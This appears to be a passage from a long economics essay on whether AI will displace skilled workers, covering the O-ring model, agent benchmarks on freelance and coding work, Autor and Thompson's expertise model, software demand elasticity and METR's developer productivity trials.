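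The same multiplication can benefit the people who do the remaining steps. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one failed step ruins the product. He called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor applies this model to automation, arguing that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

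Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a job with five steps, but only if all five go right. A worker gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, so the job succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If she improves one step to 95 per cent, the chance of success rises by 3.3 percentage points, which is worth about $33. Now suppose a machine takes over three of the other steps and gets each right 99 per cent of the time. The same improvement is then worth about $44, because an error in another step is less likely to spoil the job.

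*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this account. In its model, the quality of a product is the quality of its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she can spend longer on the rest. If the extra time in the example lets her do both remaining steps right 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Her income can therefore rise even though she does fewer of the tasks.

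An unreliable agent has the opposite effect. If it took over one of the five steps and got it right only 70 per cent of the time, the job would succeed 46 per cent of the time, and doing the other steps carefully would add less value than before. A firm might reasonably refuse such an agent even if it were free.

Economists often estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI by adding up the tasks that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks depend on one another, this method overstates how many workers AI will displace, because it ignores the increased value of the tasks that people keep. But they also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together for automating any of them to be worthwhile, even if the machines improve smoothly. An occupation could therefore appear safe for years and then lose much of its work at once.

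The O-ring account is a better argument for the analogy than the survival of plumbers, because it allows for AI doing part of the job. It holds only if people still do some step better than machines. That step must also be one that few people can do, or competition will pass the gain on to customers, as it did with London taxis once anyone with a phone could find the way.

### Freelance projects

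*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how often agents can do whole paid jobs. It uses 240 projects in 23 kinds of work. Most are samples of past work bought from experienced freelancers on Upwork, and a few dozen came from elsewhere. Each project includes a written brief, any files the client supplied, and the version a professional produced. One brief asks for five short animations of a pair of earbuds, and another for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

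For each project, an agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators review its work. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' work and missing parts in 36 per cent. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the brief required eight minutes. Some agents drew a house whose appearance changed between views. The agents did better at editing audio, making advertisements and logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

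Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If every project consisted of twenty equally hard steps, raising the reliability of each step from 83 to 96 per cent would be enough to produce the whole rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent.

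An agent that fails more than half the time can still take a lot of work from freelancers, because a client can try the agent first and hire a person only if it fails. On average this saves

(share of the work's value that the agent completes × price of a person) − cost of the agent − cost of checking

In 2025, trying the agent first was barely worthwhile. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value, or less than $8 per project tried. Running the agent cost $2.34 on average, and checking its work took an evaluator about 11 minutes, worth about $4 at the freelancers' own rates. At a completion rate of 41.3 per cent, the completed work would be worth about $261 per project tried, if the successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects. Even if running the agent and checking its work cost $50 in total, a client would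 save more than $200 per project tried.

This estimate probably overstates the agent's ability, because the evaluators could compare its work with a professional's finished version. A client has no such version, and one who knows little about architecture may accept a floor plan with a serious mistake in it.

The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also excluded open-ended jobs and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The briefs were unusually good because each came from the professional who had already done the job, and the researchers went back to ask for anything missing. They then told the agents not to ask questions. Ordinary clients, like the software customers Brooks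 described, often don't know what they want until they have seen a draft.

Other exclusions make the agents look worse. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them. They also left out desktop and mobile apps and back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors do not see. The index covers some web and game development, but it mainly tests the work of designers, animators and architects, and it is weak evidence about the work of most professional programmers.

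### Changes to software

FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, comes closer to a programmer's ordinary work. Many open-source projects have maintainers, who decide whether to accept a proposed change into the program. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the first version of the test based on projects they maintained, and spent over 40 hours on each task. A change that works correctly can still fail, for example because it alters more code than necessary or ignores the project's conventions.

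In the next version, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, an agent received the project's code and a description of one problem, and worked on it alone. Hidden tests and a maintainer's marking scheme then determined whether the change was good enough to merge. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

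The best agent in that comparison produced an acceptable change about half the time, on problems that experts had chosen for their difficulty. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI only tells programmers what to do. But in tasks of this kind, somebody has already noticed the problem, decided it is worth fixing and described it. A developer at a company may spend the morning finding out that the "bug" a customer reported is a misunderstanding and that the software needs no change.

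Agents can do much longer jobs when they know exactly what the result should be. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) described MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program after seeing only what it produces from various inputs. The agents completed week-long programming tasks. They could find out what the copy should do in any case by trying that case on the original program, while few customers can answer questions so consistently.

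### Research tasks at OpenAI

Unlike these tests, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concerns work that people needed done anyway. The company estimated how often its agents, working without human help, finished tasks that its researchers had given them.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

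Success rates depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures give a rough check on the chain formula. If mistakes simply accumulated with time, a task twice as long would be like two shorter tasks in a row, and the agents would finish 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 per cent, of the longer tasks. They actually finished 35 per cent. For March the formula gives 5 per cent, and they finished 13 per cent. The agents may recover from many of their mistakes, or researchers may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. Either way, the formula underestimates how often agents finish long jobs of this kind.

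According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the improvement since March may therefore come from people learning which tasks suit an agent, which would make agents more useful even if they were no more capable.

Success without help is a strict standard, because an agent that needs one correction in a day's work still does most of that work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, monitored experiments and repaired the systems the experiments ran on. High-level planning was only a small part of their work.

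The researchers evidently valued this help. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer may overstate what they would sacrifice. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' poor judgment and "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

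Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These results come from some of the most expert users in the world. An OpenAI researcher knows which problem she wants solved, describes it in the right terms and can take over if the agent gets stuck. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a shopkeeper could achieve with the same agent. They are much more useful for estimating how much work a firm's senior staff could stop giving to juniors.

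### Physical work

Autor opens his essay by quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who told people to "get a job in plumbing". For physical work, the analogy with the internet still largely holds, because AI can usually only advise the person who does it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such advice in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

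This is what one would expect from the TEA laser and from the people who watched experts throw darts. Words did not replace practice, even when they came from a model that could answer questions. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its models dated from mid-2025. A newer model that watched through a camera and corrected the novice's hand movements might do better. If it did, the threat to plumbers would come from cheaper workers guided by AI as they work.

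The other danger is a machine that does the physical work itself. In 2024 Autor wrote that the prospect of affordable robots for demanding physical work in unpredictable places, as opposed to factories, "remains distant", and offered driverless cars as evidence. A robot can easily turn a steering wheel, he wrote, but after enormous investment the leading technology companies had still not mastered unpredictable pedestrians, road hazards and bad weather. Installing a circuit-breaker panel looked harder than driving.

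His evidence is weaker now than when he wrote. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was already running driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco at the time. It has since expanded to Los Angeles and other cities, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Navigation apps provided information that let more people work as cab drivers, while driverless taxis do the job without a driver.

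Autor's conclusion about robots may still be right. Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, and its staff can advise a car that can't determine how to proceed. Roads also have lanes, signs and rules that everyone is supposed to follow. The space behind a kitchen wall has none of these, and a car never has to grip anything. Success at driving shows that machines can cope with unpredictable surroundings, which Autor doubted, but not that they have the dexterity for plumbing.

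General-purpose AI models are also getting better at controlling robots. Import AI, whose author co-founded Anthropic, reported in July 2026 that one of the company's models had, on its own, completed a set of robot tasks 20 times faster than the previous human record. Anthropic mentions further progress on robotics tests with Fable 5.2, which also designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Setting a record on fixed tasks is still some way from handling a day of house calls, where each home would have a different boiler.

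In the meantime, agents can take over the desk work in a trade. They can answer a plumber's messages, prepare his quotes and order his parts. The O-ring account predicts that his time will become more valuable if he does repairs well, since he can spend more of it on work that only he can do.

Robots are also much harder to multiply than software agents, because someone has to build each one, take it to the customer's house and repair it when it breaks. The fraction *c* in the cost formula may therefore stay high for a burst pipe long after it has fallen almost to zero for a website, and plumbers could keep their customers for years after the first robot fixes a leak.

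## When a tool replaces skilled workers and when it raises their value

An AI agent that does a plumber's desk work may replace his receptionist, and it may also bring him more customers by letting him reply within a minute. Economists would call the agent a substitute for the receptionist's labour, because the plumber wants fewer hours of her work at the same wage. They would call it a complement to the plumber's labour, because customers want more hours of his work.

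A tool can therefore take over part of someone's job and still complement his labour. The plumber no longer writes quotes, yet demand for his time has gone up. So a list of the tasks that AI can do is not enough to show who will lose work. That also depends on what work is left, who else can do it, and how much more customers buy at a lower price.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When machines take over a task, labour's share of income falls (the displacement effect). But the machines also lower costs, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do (the productivity effect).

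Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an industry produces $100 million worth of goods and pays its workers $60 million of that, or 60 per cent. If automation cuts labour's share to 50 per cent, output must grow by a fifth, to $120 million, for workers as a group to earn as much as before. A machine that is far cheaper than the people it replaces might raise output that much. One that is only slightly cheaper, which economists call "so-so" automation, will not, and workers lose their tasks with little to make up for it.

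The third effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines, such as designing websites in the 1990s. In the model, new tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. On this account, new tasks will not necessarily appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

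The model fits the contrast between plumbers and travel agents, since a booking website performs a task and a how-to video does not. It fits pay less well because it includes the number of tasks an occupation loses but not their difficulty.

### Bundles of tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) adds two assumptions. The first is that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines don't. Professors, for example, file their own travel claims because only they know why they took a taxi. The second is that expertise is ranked, so someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. The hardest task left in a job therefore determines who can do that job.

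In the formal model, workers' expertise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and machines can do every specialised task up to some level. A worker qualifies for an occupation if

max(*e*, *m*) ≥ *h*

where *e* is her own expertise, *m* is the level that machines have reached, and *h* is the occupation's hardest task. If *h* is 0.6, only the top 40 per cent of workers qualify. Suppose machines improve from 0.3 to 0.5. The same 40 per cent qualify, but each now produces more with the machines' help, and her pay rises. When machines reach 0.6, no specialised task is left and anyone can do the job. Newcomers arrive, and pay drops at once to the level of other jobs that need no training.

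In this model, automation takes over some of an occupation's tasks and makes workers more productive at the rest, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, but it can also make their training unnecessary. Pay rises with each advance in automation until one reaches the hardest task, so an expert's rising pay doesn't show that her expertise is safe from automation.

Automation does not always start with the easy tasks. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk. Computers took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, who kept the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Stock and inventory clerks kept the counting and shelving, but computers took over the hardest part of their job, the calculations for tracking and pricing goods.

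| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third, while their pay rose 39 per cent. Inventory clerks nearly tripled in number, but their pay fell 13 per cent. Someone could use either group to argue for or against the obsolescence claim, depending on whether they looked at jobs or wages.

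The effect of automation on skilled workers can also change within one occupation. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the thinking and left people with the walking and lifting. Robots are now taking over the physical work, and the remaining jobs may be fewer, more technical and better paid.

### What else could explain the clerks

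The expertise model explains the inventory clerks better than the accounting clerks, whose number fell by half a million. In the formal model, an occupation that loses only its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers, because anyone who could already reconcile the accounts is still qualified once the filing is gone. The occupation shrinks only relative to occupations that anyone can now enter.

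Autor and Thompson concede another possible explanation in a footnote. Computers may have made accounting clerks so productive that employers could get all the bookkeeping they wanted from fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for each occupation's work is elastic, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1 per cent.

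Saturated demand would normally hold pay down, but average pay can rise if the lowest-paid clerks leave. If an office employs one clerk at $10 an hour and another at $16, the average is $13. When the first clerk leaves, the average rises to $16, though nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson's analysis suggests that both pay rates and the mix of workers changed across occupations, but they could not separate the two effects with any confidence. So the accounting clerks' higher average pay may mean that automation makes the remaining experts more valuable, or only that it removes the less expert ones.

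### Testing the model on 303 occupations

To go beyond two examples, Autor and Thompson needed a way to measure expertise without relying on opinions about jobs. They reasoned that specialists develop short words for things they often discuss. Economists say "elasticity" to each other, but would need a whole sentence to explain it to a stranger. A word therefore suggests expertise if it is rare in ordinary reading and mostly confined to a few subjects. "Luminance", for instance, is about a thousand times rarer than "color".

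They scored the words in official American descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. To find which tasks had disappeared and which were new, they used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then matched descriptions with similar meanings. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating a keypunch and started entering data into computer systems.

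The measure produces some odd scores. In the lecture slides *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), which share the paper's title, operating punchcard machines and singing a cappella both rank far above monitoring aircraft at an airport. Executives score lower than they should because their tasks are described vaguely, as in "prepare plans". Occupations with higher scores still pay more, even when their workers have similar education.

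The table shows how changes in tasks were related, on average, to changes in pay and employment from 1980 to 2018. Each row holds the other kind of change constant.

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | About 2% higher | About 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | About 3% higher | About 14% higher |

Across the 303 occupations, pay and employment moved in opposite directions when expertise changed, as with the clerks, and moved together when the amount of work changed. Both patterns are statistically significant, but changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth left unexplained by the other factors, so they are a poor guide to the future of any single occupation.

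These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also looked at routine tasks, which computers were especially likely to take over. Such tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that later disappeared. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Compared with other occupations, pay later fell where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and rose where they had been the easy ones.

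The matching result for employment appeared only without four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators and some textile machine operators. The model assumes that every job contains some easy tasks that machines cannot do, but in these four, machines apparently left little for people to do. Excluding them is reasonable when testing what happens to occupations that keep some of their tasks, but they are the cases that best fit the obsolescence claim.

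The model can explain what satellite navigation did to cab drivers, an example Thompson uses in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. According to the Autor and Thompson slides, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew about two and a half times between 2000 and 2018. By 2018 their real pay was 16 per cent above its 1980 level, compared with 20 per cent in other occupations. Ride-hailing apps also attracted more passengers, so navigation does not account for all the new jobs. The number of proofreaders, by contrast, fell by more than half between 2000 and 2018, while their pay rose to 44 per cent above its 1980 level.

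### Coding as expert work and as routine work

The model gives opposite forecasts for software developers, depending on whether writing code was the hardest part of their job or one of the easier parts.

| | Coding was the expert task | Coding was the routine task |
|---|---|---|
| Work that remains | Explaining what the program should do and trying it out | Design, architecture and difficult faults |
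| People who can do it | Many more than before | Only those who are already experts |
| Pay | Flat or lower | Higher |
| Number of developers | Higher | Flat or lower |

The prediction that software development will survive is consistent with both forecasts. In the first, the logistics dispatcher who knows the driving rules can now make software, and professional programmers have to compete with her. In the second, the profession shrinks or stops growing while its members earn more, and they may not notice how few people are joining.

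Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise the value of some software engineers and replace the skills of others. For senior engineers, AI takes over relatively easy work, such as standard blocks of code and routine debugging, so their pay should rise as they concentrate on design. For junior engineers, it takes over writing code that works, which was the main skill they had to offer. The model predicts lower pay for beginners but possibly more of them, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field.

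The forecast about beginners' numbers already looks doubtful. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that AI coding tools reduced hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 per cent at the firms whose adoption it could study, and left hiring of experienced ones unchanged. One possible reason is that the model treats occupations as fixed bundles of tasks. If most of a junior's job was coding, a firm may not want to pay a separate person for the remaining tasks, and can give them to a senior engineer with an agent. Employment statistics also still count the dispatcher who writes her own program as a dispatcher.

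*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes AI's effect on pay as a race between productivity and scarcity. AI raises the value of what each worker produces, but it also makes workers less scarce by letting more people into the occupation. Pay rises only if the first effect is larger. Software is especially open to new entrants because developers usually need no licence. In medicine, by contrast, an AI system that diagnoses illness could let nurse practitioners do work that now belongs to doctors, but only if regulators allow it. This would raise the nurses' pay and lower the doctors'.

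Autor and Thompson think that if firms stop hiring beginners, other institutions could train the senior workers those firms will lack. They mention apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators. Electricians already learn through apprenticeships, but software firms have generally trained juniors by giving them simple work that was worth paying for.

### How much more software people would buy

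So far the argument has taken for granted that customers will buy much more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each piece of software to 40 per cent of what it was, and the price falls to 40 per cent too. If *d* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, then employment as a proportion of its old level is

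0.4 × 0.4^(−*d*) = 0.4^(1 − *d*)

The first factor is the labour in each piece of software and the second is the number of pieces that customers buy.

| Elasticity of demand | Software bought, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158% | 63% |
| 1 | 250% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 395% | 158% |
| 2 | 625% | 250% |

The same tool would eliminate more than a third of developer jobs at an elasticity of 0.5, leave employment unchanged at exactly 1, and increase it by more than half at 1.5.

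This calculation favours workers by assuming that the price falls as fast as the labour. If wages make up only half the price, and the rest goes on things like servers, sales staff and profit, the price falls to 70 per cent of its old level instead of 40. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 71 per cent more, and employment drops to 68 per cent of its old level. Keeping everybody in work would require an elasticity of about 2.6. Defenders of the analogy who say that cheaper software will greatly increase demand are therefore relying on a very large increase, and on vendors passing on their savings.

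Elasticity can also change as a market grows. A report on software developers by TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, describes how machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth in the 19th century. Cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had most of the cloth they wanted and bought little more when prices fell, so better looms no longer created jobs.

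Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the elasticity of demand for software. In *programming deflation*, the programmer Kent Beck points out that economics offers two contradictory answers: machines replace programmers, or cheaper programs become worth writing for more purposes. The second is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount people use. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the paradox to software and concludes that productivity figures alone cannot show whether demand will grow proportionally more than productivity.

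Demand for custom software could plausibly be highly elastic. A haulage firm with ten lorries might never pay $50,000 for its own scheduling program but would gladly pay $2,000, and many small firms have unusual needs. It is hard to learn from past sales how much firms would buy at such prices, because until recently nobody could offer them.

Early evidence from consumer apps is less encouraging. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined four major app marketplaces after AI coding tools arrived and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and many apps were already free, so cheaper development could do little to increase usage. The result provides little evidence about the haulage firm, which needs a scheduling program regardless of how much spare time people have.

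Demirer and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one replaces the other in making software. At 0.25, if AI became 10 per cent cheaper compared with human effort, developers would use only about 2.5 per cent more of it for each hour of their own work. That makes AI and people strong complements for now, as the O-ring account would predict when some steps still need a person. Developers are not guaranteed more work, because that also depends on customers' demand for software, which the elasticity does not measure.

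Other signs of demand are hard to interpret. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that a drop in questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow reflects lower demand for shared answers, and that a freelance job can disappear without the client building anything to replace it. It recommends measuring whether people keep using and maintaining what they build, because the number of new projects shows little. If the haulage firm's dispatcher builds the program herself, she increases the use of software without buying any or hiring a developer.

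### When AI can also do the new work

Rising demand helps developers only if people do enough of the additional work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, which created jobs in the simple calculation, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8, because firms then grew enough to add AI workers without cutting human ones. At 1.5, about 60 per cent of the human jobs lost came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, so people with jobs might have seen little sign of trouble. The exact figures depend on the simulation's design, but an elasticity above one may not be enough to protect human jobs when AI can fill the new positions too.

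Extending the simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program once cost $100, all of it for labour, and running the AI now costs $10 however much of the work it does. Assume also that demand has an elasticity of 1.5.

| Human work left in each program | Price | Programs bought, compared with before | Human employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $40 | 395% | 119% |
| 10% | $20 | 1,118% | 112% |
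| 5% | $15 | 1,721% | 86% |
| 1% | $11 | 2,741% | 27% |

At first, demand grows enough to more than make up for the smaller amount of human work in each program. Once the cost of the AI makes up most of the price, removing more human work hardly lowers the price, so customers have little reason to buy more and employment falls. Employment among developers could therefore reach a record high and later fall steeply, even if demand stays as elastic as ever.

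New kinds of work are the other source of hope. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that did not exist before 1970. These jobs pay similar workers more than older jobs do, and the premium is four times as large for jobs that arose from new technology. The premium shrinks as more people learn the skills. The jobs go disproportionately to people under 30 and to the better educated, so they may do little to help experienced workers whose skills have lost their value.

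Autor and Thompson reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only a limited amount of new expertise to master. They are probably right, since few people in 1980 could have imagined a data scientist. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's third effect depends on people having a comparative advantage over machines in the new tasks. New tasks used to go to people almost automatically, because nobody had yet built machines for them. A general-purpose AI system may be able to do a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it. Choosing experiments for other AI systems to run looked like new work for people, but the best models already do it more efficiently than the experts who have competed with them.

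People might still have jobs even if AI could do everything better, as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses. But those jobs might pay little. If an AI system can do an hour of a developer's work for $5, a client who cares only about the result will not pay the developer much more than $5 for it. She could charge more only if the client wanted a human to do the work or the law required it.

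In chess and Go, teams of people and computers briefly beat both unaided people and computers playing alone. Then the programs improved, and the human partners no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suspect that customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

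## Experiments on who gains from AI help

In most office work, unlike in chess, people still add something to what AI can do, and researchers have run experiments to measure how much of that contribution depends on skill. AI resembles Autor's wiring video if it mainly helps people who already know the job, but it threatens the higher pay experts earn if it lets beginners match them.

### The early trials

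In the first experiments, beginners gained the most. In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and their work scored 18 per cent higher. The weaker writers improved most, which narrowed the gap with the stronger ones.

Programming seemed to follow the same pattern. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Sida Peng and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Developers who had it wrote a simple web server about 55 per cent faster, and the less experienced seemed to gain most. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that this figure, the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers, came from 95 developers doing a single exercise.

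*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined trials of a similar tool among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The tool raised output by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 6 and 46 per cent. Less experienced developers again gained most, as novices did in the customer-support study. These results are now out of date, because the tools only drafted text or finished lines of code.

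Radiologists were an early exception. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists' accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

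So being good at reading X-rays did not make radiologists good at using an AI that reads them. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

### Experts working on familiar code

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial with experienced programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

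Each developer listed real jobs from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but they didn't have to use AI.

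Several earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can inflate without getting more done. Here the developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, so the measure was simply

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI, so one that would have taken 100 minutes without it took 119. The developers had expected such a job to take 76 minutes with AI, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the jobs done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 per cent figure corrects for that.

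Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. Still, 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial, perhaps because it made the work feel easier.

AI slowed the developers down more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer, using a tool for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Others complained that AI behaved like a newcomer to the project because it lacked local knowledge, such as the fact that an odd-looking line of code had to stay so that the program could still handle old data.

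In early 2025, AI seemed to help these experts least where they knew most, which fits poorly with Autor's account, in which a tool extends what an expert can do. AI was hardly a threat to them either, since their own knowledge of the code was still better than anything it could offer. Becker and colleagues warn, however, that 246 tasks are too few to compare kinds of task reliably.

### The follow-up that lost its control group

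METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside ten from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
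| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results is statistically distinguishable from no effect, but METR believes both understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped to $50 an hour. Among participants, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

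Suppose a developer has 30 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for ten of them and does nothing for the rest. Across all 30, AI saves her a sixth of her time, or 17 per cent. If she withholds five of those ten from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10 per cent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate what the missing tasks and developers would have added. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it arrived at a speedup of about 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall in METR's data. That would be useful, but it is far less than many users report. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, so the recorded times are doubtful.

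The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore not evidence about agents in late 2026. The more durable lesson is that the developers believed AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing them down.

### Agents and the work that follows

Larger studies have not been able to assign AI tools at random. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete and both local and remote agents raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180 per cent. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent.

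The likely reason is that people still have to review and release what the agents write. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found evidence for this at 718 companies. After a company adopted agents, its developers produced more code, but reviews took longer, included more comments and more often ended in requests for changes. An agent can thus make a junior developer faster while giving more work to the senior developer who checks the code, which may also make the senior developer's job more secure.

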